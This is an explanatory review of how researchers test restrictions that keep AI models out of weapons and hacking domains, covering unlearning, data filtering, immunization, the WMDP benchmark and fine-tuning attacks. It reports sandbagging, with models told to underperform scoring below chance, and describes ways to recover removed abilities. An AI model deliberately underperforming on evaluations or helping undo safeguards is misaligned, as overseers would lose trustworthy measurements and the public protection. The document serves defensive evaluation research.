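# Testing restrictions on what AI models can do in sensitive domains: benchmarks, costs and skilled adversaries

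## What a restriction is and what a test of it must show

A large AI model learns from an enormous body of text or images, and some of what it learns concerns subjects its developer would rather keep it out of, such as biological weapons, chemical weapons and breaking into computer systems. A restriction is any change to a model, or to what surrounds it, meant to keep the model from being useful in such a subject, which is called the restricted domain. Researchers test a restriction by giving the model questions and tasks, attacking it to try to get around the restriction, and checking what other abilities it lost.

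A model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and answers requests over the internet. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can freely download, so anyone can also change them. People usually do this by fine-tuning, which is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples. Many organizations fine-tune models on their own documents for legitimate reasons, but the same procedure can restore an ability that the developer removed.

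Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because nobody can recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the risks of release as irreversible and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove.

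### Where developers build restrictions in

The earliest place is the training data. Data filtering leaves material on the restricted domain out before training starts. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch this way. Their strictest version dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of dual-use biology vocabulary, which came to 8.42% of the main training documents. (A word list is a blunt tool, and they chose to throw out too much instead of too little.)

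Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Many methods train the model to forget some text and retain other text at the same time. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the developer minimizes L_r − λL_f, where L_r is the model's error on text it should keep, L_f is its error on text it should forget, and λ sets the weight given to forgetting. A larger λ makes the model forget more but tends to damage more of what it should have kept.

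Immunization prepares a model for fine-tuning that has not happened yet. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) describes the goal as making fine-tuning difficult for a harmful task but not for other tasks, while keeping the model good at its original task. *SOPHON* (2024) calls the same idea non-fine-tunable learning, and reports that fine-tuning its protected models for a restricted task took about as much work as training from scratch, or more. Developers usually immunize a model by simulating an attacker during training and adjusting the model until the simulated attack works badly.

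Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests but leaves its knowledge intact. It is the easiest of these changes to undo on an open-weight model. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, point out that a small fine-tuning run can remove the refusals, because the underlying abilities are still in the weights.

Safety filters are separate models, or small detectors attached to the main model's internal activity, that read requests and answers and block some of them. A filter changes the service but leaves the model as it was. It is still the natural comparison for the other methods because it has the same job, a tester can send the same forbidden requests to a filtered model and an unlearned one, and the developer of a closed model can use either or both. Once the weights are public, however, anyone who runs the model can trivially switch off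 an external filter, as Casper and colleagues note, so any remaining protection has to come from the weights. Developers have begun to build such protection into real releases, including gpt-oss, though *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists its effectiveness against real attacks as uncertain.

### Four claims that sound alike

When a restricted model scores badly on a test of its restricted domain, people make any of four claims about it: that it does not answer, that it cannot answer, that it never learned the subject, or that nobody could easily teach it. They use these claims more or less interchangeably, but evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

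The claim that a model *does not answer* covers only particular questions in a particular wording. In the terms of *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), the model does not "exhibit" the capability.

The claim that a model *cannot answer* is much stronger. Greenblatt and colleagues say a model "possesses" a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single words from French to English, asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. To show that a model lacks a capability, a tester would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Proud and Fram, for instance, found models that refused a direct question but still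 picked the right answer from a list.

The claim that a model *never learned* something is about its training history. For an unlearned model, it means that the model should behave like one the developer trained from scratch without the forbidden material. Shankar and colleagues call this true forgetting, and none of the methods they reviewed achieves it. There is also no way to check for it directly. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) avoids this problem by using facts about invented entities, which cannot have been in any model's training data because nobody had written about them. This works for calibrating a detector, but it does not show what a given model has learned about virology.

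Finally, the claim that nobody can *easily make it learn* is about the data, training steps, compute, time or money needed to get the ability back. The word "easily" is necessary because, as Proud and Fram observe, an attacker with enough compute can train a new model from nothing, so no edit to the weights makes recovery impossible.

The field's vocabulary makes the confusion worse. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as concealed if a prompt alone, with no change to the weights, can recover it, and as erased if not. By this test, several standard unlearning methods erase abilities, though the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can relearn some of what they erased. Shankar and colleagues would classify most of these methods as suppressing behaviour. Both descriptions can be true of one model, because "erased" here means roughly that the model cannot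 answer, while true forgetting would leave it as if it had never learned the material. A reader who sees "erased" in an abstract may take it to mean permanently removed, which the paper does not claim.

### Where the claims come apart

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model gives wrong answers on purpose. On a multiple-choice test, a model that doesn't know the answers should score about as well as guessing would. To score much worse, it generally needs some idea of which option is right. Clinical psychologists use this logic to catch patients who feign memory loss, and *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) applied it to three small language models, using ten-option questions on which guessing gets 10%. When told to underperform deliberately, the models did not fall significantly below 10% in any of twelve combinations of model and subject. Two of them largely ignored the instruction.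 The third, Llama-3-8B, chose E or F in about 58% of its answers, regardless of which option was right. When asked for the *least likely* option instead, the two models that had largely ignored the first instruction scored as low as 2.4%. They knew enough to score below chance, but the instruction to underperform had not made them do so.

Larger models do score below chance when told to underperform. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, asked Claude Opus 5 to perform at a fifth of its ability on four-option questions. It got 1.2% right, where guessing gets 25%. That score is clearly not the result of ignorance, but a more careful sandbagger could aim for 25%. Gan and colleagues also trained a model to imitate a weaker one and could set its score to within about two points of a chosen target. The manipulation was still detectable from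 the wrong answers, because at the deepest setting up to 97% of the new errors were the same letter. However, someone who knew about this pattern could correct for it. A score well below chance is therefore good evidence that a model has the knowledge being tested, but a score at chance is only weak evidence that it lacks it. Testers ought to publish the distribution of wrong answers along with the total score.

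Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to do good work only when a password appeared in the prompt, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password by fine-tuning on good answers. On tasks that call for a long answer, such as writing code, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, though multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. One worked solution is not enough to teach programming, so the demonstration must have unlocked a skill the model already had. Demonstrations from one easily recognized subset of problems also restored performance on the rest, which supports the same conclusion.

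Experimenters know that a password-locked model has the hidden ability because they put it there. When fine-tuning restores an ability to an unlearned model, it might be unlocking old knowledge or teaching it again, and Greenblatt and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to tell apart. The best available comparison is probably with a model that never learned the subject in training. If the unlearned model recovers the ability from far fewer examples than that model needs to learn it, the knowledge was never gone. The distinction doesn't matter to someone planning misuse, because a few examples restored the ability either way.

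The remaining hard case is a model that never learned a subject but receives a document about it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from biology abstracts and asked them both "closed-book" and "open-book", with the relevant abstract in the prompt for the open-book version. Their filtered models did well on the open-book version. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights without impairing the models' ability to read. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had already argued that this must happen even after perfect unlearning. In their toy example, a model has lost the concept "tiger" but still has "cat", "big" and "striped", because it needs them for other animals. A one-sentence definition in the prompt lets it reason about tigers again. They conclude that developers will need to filter content whatever they do to the weights.

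Whether an open-book success means that the restriction failed depends on what the restriction was for. O'Brien and colleagues remark that a person who can find the document can also read it, in which case the model adds little. That seems right when the passage contains the answer, but less convincing when the work lies in combining twenty papers. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool does worse on complex tasks than a model that has the knowledge. In some settings, the developer wants the model to give the open-book answer. *Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (2025) treats some unlearned models as defective because they cannot use an unlearned fact even when the user supplies it. Asked about an author who grew up in Karachi, one model placed her childhood in Tokyo and another produced a string of meaningless fragments.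 A tester therefore has to decide before the test whether supplying documents counts as an attack.

### The test condition

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, wrote down a condition that makes these choices explicit. A restricted model passes if both of the following hold:

> ΔU_retain(θ; θ₀) ≤ ε
>
> max M_f(cast(a(θ))) ≤ τ, taking the maximum over all a in A(B) and all f in F

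The formula sets two conditions. The model's loss on abilities it should keep must stay below a bound, and its best score in the restricted domain must stay below a threshold under any attack within a budget and any question format. The symbols are defined below.

- θ₀ stands for the weights before the restriction and θ for the weights after it.
- ΔU_retain is the loss on retained abilities, and ε is the largest loss the developer will accept. When Proud and Fram tried to remove skill in the programming language Perl, they let the pass rates in Python and Bash fall by less than 0.10 each. They also let prediction error on general text rise by less than 0.05 nats (a logarithmic unit of that error).
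- a is one attack, and a(θ) is the model after it. B is the attacker's budget, and A(B) is the set of all attacks that fit within it. Leaving the model alone should count as one of them.
- f is a question format, such as multiple choice or a written answer, and F is the set of formats in the test.
- M_f is the score in the restricted domain in format f, and τ is the highest score the developer will accept.
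- cast means rounding the weights to the precision at which people will actually run the model. Coarse rounding can wipe out small changes, whether the developer or the attacker made them, so a score taken at training precision may mislead.

Test reports leave out the maximum more easily than any other part. The example below uses invented numbers for two restricted models, with scores rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is the unrestricted model's score. τ is 0.30.

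| Attack | Question format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Written answer | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| None | Multiple choice | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Changed prompt | Written answer | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Changed prompt | Multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuning | Written answer | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuning | Multiple choice | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| **Average** | | **0.20** | **0.24** |
| **Maximum** | | **0.90** | **0.29** |

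Going by the average, Model A is the safer of the two. But an attacker does not pick a row at random. Once somebody finds the 0.90, everyone who hears of it can use it, and Model A's restriction is close to worthless. Model B leaks a little everywhere and passes. An average is also easy to flatter: add six more feeble attacks that each score 0.02, and Model A's falls from 0.20 to 0.11 although nothing about the model has changed. Adding attacks can never lower the maximum. (It has a drawback of its own, which is that the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck, so a careful tester reruns the winning attack on fresh questions.)

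Most of the claims above are special cases of this condition. *Does not answer* is a single row of the table. *Cannot answer* covers every format and every prompt, with no changes to the weights. *Cannot cheaply be made to learn* is the whole condition, with B defining "cheaply". *Never learned* is not included because the test measures the maximum, not the model's history, though a developer might hope that this history will keep the maximum low.

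Nobody can run every attack in A(B), and O'Brien and colleagues say their own experiments give only a lower bound on the worst case. A test can therefore prove that a restriction fails, but a restriction that passes may still fail against a stronger attack. Because τ is only a ceiling, a model can also pass by deliberately underperforming. Claude Opus 5, which scored 1.2% when told to underperform, would pass easily unless the attacks included one that drew out its real effort.

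The attacker's budget in a test matters as much as the score. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (Rosati et al., 2024) distinguishes strong resistance, where no amount of fine-tuning pushes the model past the threshold, from weak resistance, where doing so takes more steps than the attacker's budget allows. Nearly all published results show weak resistance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, far more than earlier methods withstood, but they note that this is not a very large amount in absolute terms.

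### Useful, restricted and adaptable

A model could meet Proud and Fram's condition and still be a poor choice for release. If its weights resisted *all* further training, the model would keep its present abilities and no attacker could teach it anything, but a hospital or software firm that downloaded it couldn't adapt it either.

In the immunization literature, Rosati and colleagues call this requirement trainability, meaning that honest users should be able to fine-tune the protected model on a harmless task to about the same standard, in about the same number of steps, as the unprotected one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, add two other requirements, that the model stays good at its primary task and that attackers cannot adapt it to the harmful one. In the notation above, trainability means that for any honest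 adaptation b, the model b(θ) should do about as well on its new task as b(θ₀).

Rosati and colleagues treat trainability, the ability to train a protected model for harmless purposes, as optional because a defence can work without it. But they give a good reason to want it. People who cannot do harmless training on a model will come under pressure to remove the protection, even if they mean no harm. If the model is open-weight, one published copy without the protection would give everyone else access to an unprotected model.

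Researchers measure this requirement less often than the other two. In one experiment, Proud and Fram tested whether edited models could still learn newly invented facts. The edited models learned 5 of 8 and the original learned 6 of 8, which Proud and Fram acknowledge rules out little beyond a total collapse of learning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a method that slows harmful fine-tuning by attackers who choose their own settings within a budget, while largely preserving the model's usefulness and trainability.

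Adapting a model for a legitimate purpose can also break a restriction by accident. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats. For the models trained on filtered data, scores in the restricted domain did not change. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen material, quickly stopped working under the same fine-tuning, though it had blocked the open-book answers that filtering let through. Each model adapted for a legitimate purpose therefore needs two scores, one on the user's task and one on the restricted domain.

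## Choosing tests that stand in for dangerous abilities

Researchers can rarely test a model on real questions or tasks involving weapons and cyberattacks. Publishing a test that asks for dangerous information would give attackers a list of what they need to know, with an answer key. Companies and governments do run such tests in private, with experts marking the answers. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) object that outsiders cannot build on private tests, and that each test covers only a few routes to harm, so a model that does badly may still help an attacker along a route the test leaves out.

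Even a perfect written exam would not show whether somebody could produce a pathogen in a laboratory or break into a real network with a model's help. Testers cannot let a volunteer make a weapon to find out. Researchers therefore use proxies, which are safer or cheaper tests that stand in for the dangerous ability. Some proxies ask about the real subject but avoid its most hazardous parts. Others replace it with a harmless subject that the experimenters treat as forbidden.

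### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, asks about the real subjects. Li and colleagues released it in March 2024, after academics and consultants had spent more than $200,000 developing it. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. (The Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark* counted 4,157 in the first release, so some of the earliest results come from a slightly different test.)

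Li and colleagues started from threat models, which are accounts of the stages an attacker would go through, and sorted the relevant knowledge into three levels. A model should keep general knowledge, such as what mitochondria do. It should not have instructions for making a weapon, and the test contains no questions about those. WMDP covers the expert knowledge in between, which they call a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. In biology, for example, published research on enhancing pathogens is a precursor to designing new ones. Chemistry topics can range from harmless to very sensitive, so they chose questions near the boundary. The cybersecurity questions cover the components of a cyberweapon that have mainly offensive uses. They hoped that a model that loses this middle level will also lose the dangerous knowledge that depends on it.

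At least two experts from different organizations checked every question for quality. Experts also removed anything they considered sensitive, and two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Lawyers assessed the whole set against US export controls. The team removed 122 sensitive biology questions and kept them private.

An unlearning method could lower the WMDP score just by damaging the whole model. Researchers therefore pair WMDP with MMLU, a general exam that *ICCU* (2026) describes as roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. They aim to lower the WMDP score to chance, about 25%, while keeping the MMLU score unchanged.

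Li and colleagues demonstrated this with RMU, their own unlearning method. RMU trains a model so that hazardous text sets off strong, meaningless activity inside it, while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before. They applied it to Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. Its biology score fell from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, but its MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. An earlier method called SSD cut the cybersecurity score to 35.0%, but it also did a lot of general damage, lowering the MMLU score to 40.7%.

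WMDP is old for an AI benchmark, but it is still the usual test of unlearning in 2026. Shankar and colleagues list it among the field's four main benchmarks, and *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare nine methods. Researchers use WMDP mostly for practical reasons. A program can mark the answers, and the benchmark's makers supply text for the model to forget. *ICCU* adds that WMDP works on an off-the-shelf model, whereas TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious people, requires extra training first.

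Researchers can also reuse old results. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes Zephyr-7B as the benchmark's standard model, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports scores for it and for the even smaller Phi-1.5B. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) uses Zephyr-7B so that it can take its comparison figures from the 2024 paper.

Despite this convenience, scores from different papers are not exactly comparable. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports scores of 43.10% on cybersecurity and 58.90% on MMLU for the unrestricted Zephyr-7B, while Li and colleagues reported 44.0% and 58.1%. These scores differ by nearly a point even though neither paper had restricted the model yet. The new method lowers the cybersecurity score to 26.47%, compared with 28.2% for RMU in 2024. A lead of less than two points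 over a figure taken from another paper is too small to mean much. Zephyr-7B also dates from 2023, so these results help to rank unlearning methods but provide little information about the models that worry developers today.

Developers also run WMDP on new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests a model called Beam on all 408 chemistry questions, but cautions that they measure knowledge and do not directly test the ability to develop or use chemical weapons.

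### Harmless subjects treated as forbidden

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep a model from learning medicine while still letting it learn biology. They used medicine as a stand-in because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, and an experiment cannot show the removal of an ability that the model would never have had. Proud and Fram used Perl as their stand-in. Other researchers have used capital cities, car models or a painter's style, and Li and colleagues released versions of their test with economics, law and physics as the forbidden subject.

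The main advantage of testing on a harmless subject is that experimenters can publish the questions, the training text, the model's answers and every attack that worked, so anyone can repeat the experiment. Good exams often exist already. Rathi and Radford took questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, and also had their models answer health questions that people commonly search for. A harmless subject also helps to distinguish missing knowledge from refusal. Developers have little reason to train a chatbot to refuse questions about Perl, so a failure to answer one is more likely to reflect missing knowledge.

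A stand-in subject is useful only if the unrestricted model is good at it. Rathi and Radford found that their smaller models scored too low on medical exams to show whether filtering had worked, so they gave the exams only to their largest model, which has 1.8 billion weights.

The stand-in may also be easier to relearn than the real subject. Medical text is plentiful, but O'Brien and colleagues suspect that getting good training data would be a major obstacle for anyone retraining a model on hazardous material. An experiment on medicine lacks that obstacle, so it could make a restriction look easier to undo than it would be in practice.

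Some researchers test models on the dangerous subject itself, but without exam questions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes removing material on virology, cybersecurity and nuclear topics, then measuring how much worse the model becomes at predicting text on those subjects. This avoids publishing hazardous questions, but prediction error is an even less direct measure than an exam score of what an attacker could do with the model.

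### From a proxy score to the dangerous ability

Suppose a restricted model scores 26% on WMDP, or fails a medical exam that it would otherwise have passed. Its developer would like to conclude that the same restriction leaves a model of little use to someone planning real harm. That conclusion depends on the premises below, the last of which matters only when the test covered a harmless subject.

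| Premise | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The questions cover the knowledge an attacker needs | Partly, with some evidence from withheld questions | Weakly, with few questions and no such check | Partly, though threats keep changing |
| Written knowledge predicts practical ability | Disputed | Little evidence | Testers can check directly |
| The test was not in the training data | Unlikely | Uncertain | Uncertain, but many questions need reasoning |
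| Results on a harmless subject carry over | Plausible for facts | Little evidence | Doubtful, because attack and defence overlap |

Li and colleagues used the 122 withheld biology questions to check whether results on their public benchmark carry over to more sensitive material. Zephyr-7B scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning with RMU, so the unlearning also affected knowledge too sensitive to publish. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one method. The withheld questions were also written through the same process as the public ones, so anything missing from the threat models is probably missing from both sets. The public test also has deliberate gaps, because the writers left out areas of biology they thought unsafe even to list.

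Chemistry has no withheld set, and its 408 questions give a noisy score. A model that guesses every answer will usually score between 21% and 29%. The cybersecurity part is larger but uneven. About 1,240 of its questions cover finding weaknesses and building attacks, which Li and colleagues emphasized because they consider that stage the hardest for attackers, and only 20 cover reconnaissance. A good result in one domain is also no evidence of a good result in the others. When Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, its chemistry score stayed at 45.8%.

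Some questions may not measure knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of WMDP. A restriction could lower a model's score by disrupting this shortcut, and an attack could raise the score by restoring it. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports weak evidence of this in cybersecurity. Among 21 questions on which an attack improved an unlearned model's accuracy, the right answer was the longest one 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other seven questions. The sample is tiny, but the result is a good reason to use the rebuilt versions of WMDP that remove such giveaways.

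**Practical ability.** According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks knowledge it would need to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into a working plan. Tests of restrictions rely on the inference from low scores, which is safer, at least when nobody gives the model documents containing the missing knowledge. But how much danger a restriction removes also depends on how much that knowledge would have helped an attacker.

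In biology, AI models seem to help novices much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review a randomized trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virology procedure. Access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. In another study, of computer-based tasks only, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with just the internet.

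The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work, though Chan and colleagues also cite an analysis that concludes this barrier is overstated. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8% and virologists working within their own specialties scored 22.1%, but Chan and colleagues caution that the test does not establish an ability to carry out a whole experiment. The laboratory trial also has a limitation. It used models that are now more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

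Chan and colleagues describe two chemistry systems, ChemCrow and Coscientist, that combined GPT-4 with automated equipment to plan and carry out reactions. These systems turned written knowledge into practical results, but with a well-equipped laboratory. Li and colleagues expect most people making chemical weapons to work outside regulated laboratories, where the same chemistry is much harder.

Testers need this inference least in cybersecurity, because intrusions happen on computers and testers can set one up for the model to attack. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) criticizes WMDP for measuring knowledge more than procedural skill. It recommends having models write working attacks on deliberately vulnerable software in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the attacks can do no harm. WMDP is cheaper and easier to run, but a developer who wants to know whether a restricted model can still break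 into systems should test that directly.

**Contamination** occurs when test material ends up in a model's training data. Li and colleagues expect it to affect biology especially, because many of the biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably already trained on. The questions themselves have also been public since 2024. Contamination can make an unrestricted model look more knowledgeable than it is. It could also exaggerate the effect of a restriction, if unlearning erases memorized answers but leaves a broader understanding of the subject.

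About 880 of the cybersecurity questions are less exposed to the first problem because they ask the model to interpret code or network data, which takes more than memorized facts. A model trained on the questions and their answers could still repeat the answers.

A restriction can also fit the test too closely. Li and colleagues wanted unlearning methods to use related papers, without access to the WMDP questions. But *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) describes a method that uses 80% of the questions during unlearning and keeps 20% for the final test. Its result shows forgetting on unseen questions by the same writers, which is easier to achieve than forgetting a whole field. In chemistry, 20% is only about 82 questions, and a model that guesses could score anywhere from roughly 16% to 34%.

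O'Brien and colleagues built their filter's word list from WMDP's collection of biology papers, which is also the source of its exam questions, though they did not use the questions themselves. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on papers from the same collection. The shared source helps the filter, because its vocabulary matches the exam, but it also helps the attacker. Neither result shows what would happen with hazardous material that uses different vocabulary.

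Li and colleagues suggest writing new questions from papers published after a model's training data ends. These questions work only until the next model trains on those papers. Private questions last longer, but outsiders cannot inspect them, and WMDP was meant to solve that problem.

Li and colleagues' experiments on harmless subjects (economics, law and physics) give a rough idea of how well results carry over. They used the same method and model, Zephyr-7B, and tested the model on a closely related subject it was supposed to retain. The last column shows how much of the model's above-chance score on that related subject was lost.

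| Forbidden subject | Score before and after | Related subject to keep | Score before and after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 60.2% → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6% → 41.2% | 21% |
| Physics | 38.8% → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6% → 29.2% | 56% |
| Law | 56.7% → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3% → 37.0% | 74% |

Scores in all three forbidden subjects fell nearly to chance, but the damage to related subjects varied a great deal. The exact shares are noisy, especially for mathematics, where the model started less than ten points above guessing. Still, an experimenter who had tried only economics would have badly underestimated the damage in law. There is little reason to expect these subjects to predict the damage in virology any better.

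The type of ability matters too. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked for biological knowledge, while other groups had mixed results when they filtered out toxic language. O'Brien's group suspects that filtering works well for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but poorly for general tendencies. If so, medicine is a reasonable stand-in for the factual side of hazardous biology, but a painter's style is a poor one.

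Removing Perl cleanly from a model would not show that a developer could remove hacking cleanly. Both are coding skills, but programmers can use other languages instead of Perl, while defenders need the knowledge that attackers use. Li and colleagues note that most cybersecurity knowledge serves both. None of the stand-ins is especially close to chemistry, and Li and colleagues did not try to make a model unlearn chemistry itself, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to its general abilities.

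## Classification tasks and generation tasks

WMDP is a multiple-choice test, but people usually ask chatbots to write something. A restriction can affect a model's ability to choose the right answer very differently from its ability to write text, so testers need to know which ability a score measures.

In a classification task, the model picks from fixed options, such as the four answers to an exam question or ten possible labels for an image. Its score is accuracy, the share of items it gets right. Guessing among k equally common answers scores about 1/k, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. In a generation task, the model produces text, a program or an image, and a person or another program grades it. Random typing almost never produces a working program, so guessing usually scores close to zero.

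A classification score at chance shows that the model's choices had nothing to do with the right answers. If the questions are sound and the model was trying, this is fairly good evidence of missing knowledge, since recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. A low generation score shows only that the model did not produce a good answer this time. It may lack the knowledge, but it may also have refused, stopped halfway or written gibberish. (High scores have the opposite weakness. A model whose program passes its tests can clearly write that program, but a model that picks right answers may just be good at multiple-choice tests.)

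### SOPHON

*SOPHON* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2024) tested immunization with both kinds of task, but only for images. It addresses the concern that someone could download a trained image model and fine-tune it, for example, to infer private traits from photographs or produce violent pictures. The experiments used harmless stand-ins for these tasks.

The researchers simulated an attacker, as immunization methods usually do. They fine-tuned copies of the model on restricted images for up to 50 rounds and adjusted the model so that future copies would do worse on such images. They alternated this process with ordinary training on the model's original task.

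To make the copies worse, the researchers minimized −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that a classifier gives to the right label. They chose this over the more obvious method of maximizing the training error, −log p, which tends to diverge because the corrections grow along with the error. With −log(1 − p), the corrections shrink to zero as p approaches zero. The researchers also tried training the classifier to give every label the same probability. For the image generator, they minimized the size of its output to teach it to do nothing with restricted pictures.

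The tests covered seven restricted domains and six model architectures. Five domains were classification tasks, three of which used pictures of everyday things such as animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10, CINIC and STL) and two of which used pictures of digits (MNIST and SVHN). The other two were generation tasks that used pictures of faces (CelebA and FFHQ). Five architectures were classifiers, and the sixth was a diffusion model, which learns to predict the noise added to a picture and can then create new pictures by removing noise step by step.

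The researchers measured the classifiers' accuracy after a given amount of fine-tuning. For the diffusion model, they measured the mean squared error of its noise predictions, on a scale where always predicting "no noise" scores about 1. They did not grade the faces that the model could create, but they published some noisy photographs that it had tried to clean up.

*SOPHON* sets the standard that fine-tuning the protected model should take at least as much effort as training a new model from scratch on the same restricted data. A stricter standard would be pointless, because an attacker can always train a new model. An attacker has partly succeeded if fine-tuning the protected model gives better results than training a new one, but worse results than fine-tuning the unprotected one. The table gives the results after 20 passes through the training data.

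| Restricted data | Measure | New model, from scratch | Unprotected model, fine-tuned | Protected model, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% |
| CINIC | Accuracy | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% |
| STL | Accuracy | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| MNIST | Accuracy | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% |
| SVHN | Accuracy | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% |
| CelebA | Error (lower is better for the attacker) | 0.479 | 0.445 (15 passes) | 0.705 |

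On FFHQ, too, the protected model had a higher error than a new model. Across the five classifier architectures, protected models reached only 11.9% to 18.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The main classifier's accuracy on its original task fell from 99.6% to between 96.2% and 97.8%, depending on the restricted data.

Most of the classification scores are close to the 10% expected from guessing, but on SVHN the protected model scored exactly 19.6% at every check after fine-tuning began, in every run. About 19.6% of SVHN's test images show the digit 1, so the model was almost certainly answering "1" every time. When labels are unevenly distributed, as they are here, the baseline should be the share of the most common label.

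A classifier that always gives the same answer might still contain useful knowledge that its last layer doesn't use. The researchers checked for this by replacing the last layer and training only the new one. The unprotected model then reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the protected one 10.4%, which suggests that the protection had also affected earlier layers.

However, some useful knowledge survived. The results in the table come from one standard training algorithm. With three others, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had begun to climb by the end of the 20 passes, so the researchers continued for another 30. Two of the three then reached 78.8% and 75.6%, well above the roughly 64% reached by a new model. The third averaged 49.8% but varied enormously between runs. The researchers estimated that this took about ten times the effort of training from scratch. The protection therefore met its standard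 for attacker effort, but the attacker still ended up with a better model than a new one, which should not happen if the protected model had lost everything useful. The diffusion model's error was also still falling when its test stopped, from 0.750 after 15 passes to 0.705 after 20. Li, Wang and colleagues have since argued that immunization in general cannot reliably prevent harmful adaptation.

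In the tests of different training settings, several protected models classified only about 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, far below the 10% expected from guessing. As with the language models that scored below chance, this suggests they had kept some information about the right answers. The most likely explanation is the −log(1 − p) objective, which trains a model to avoid the right label.

### Facts that a model won't write down

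Proud and Fram tested language models on the same facts in different formats. They trained two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to refuse certain geography questions and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusal. When asked directly, both versions refused all 159 test questions in their written answers.

They then had a much weaker model suggest possible answers, and asked the restricted models whether each suggestion was correct, yes or no. The suggestion with the strongest "yes" counted as the model's choice. When the true answer was among the suggestions, the restricted models, with no further training, chose it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the intact model.

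Over all 159 questions, including those where the weaker model never suggested the true answer, the restricted models chose correctly 83.7% of the time. The weaker model's majority answers were right 85.2% of the time, so anyone who wanted the answers could have asked it instead. Proud and Fram also note that they had looked at some of the 159 facts while planning the experiment. The result is strong evidence that the restricted models still contained most of the answers, but it does not show that an attacker would gain anything by using them.

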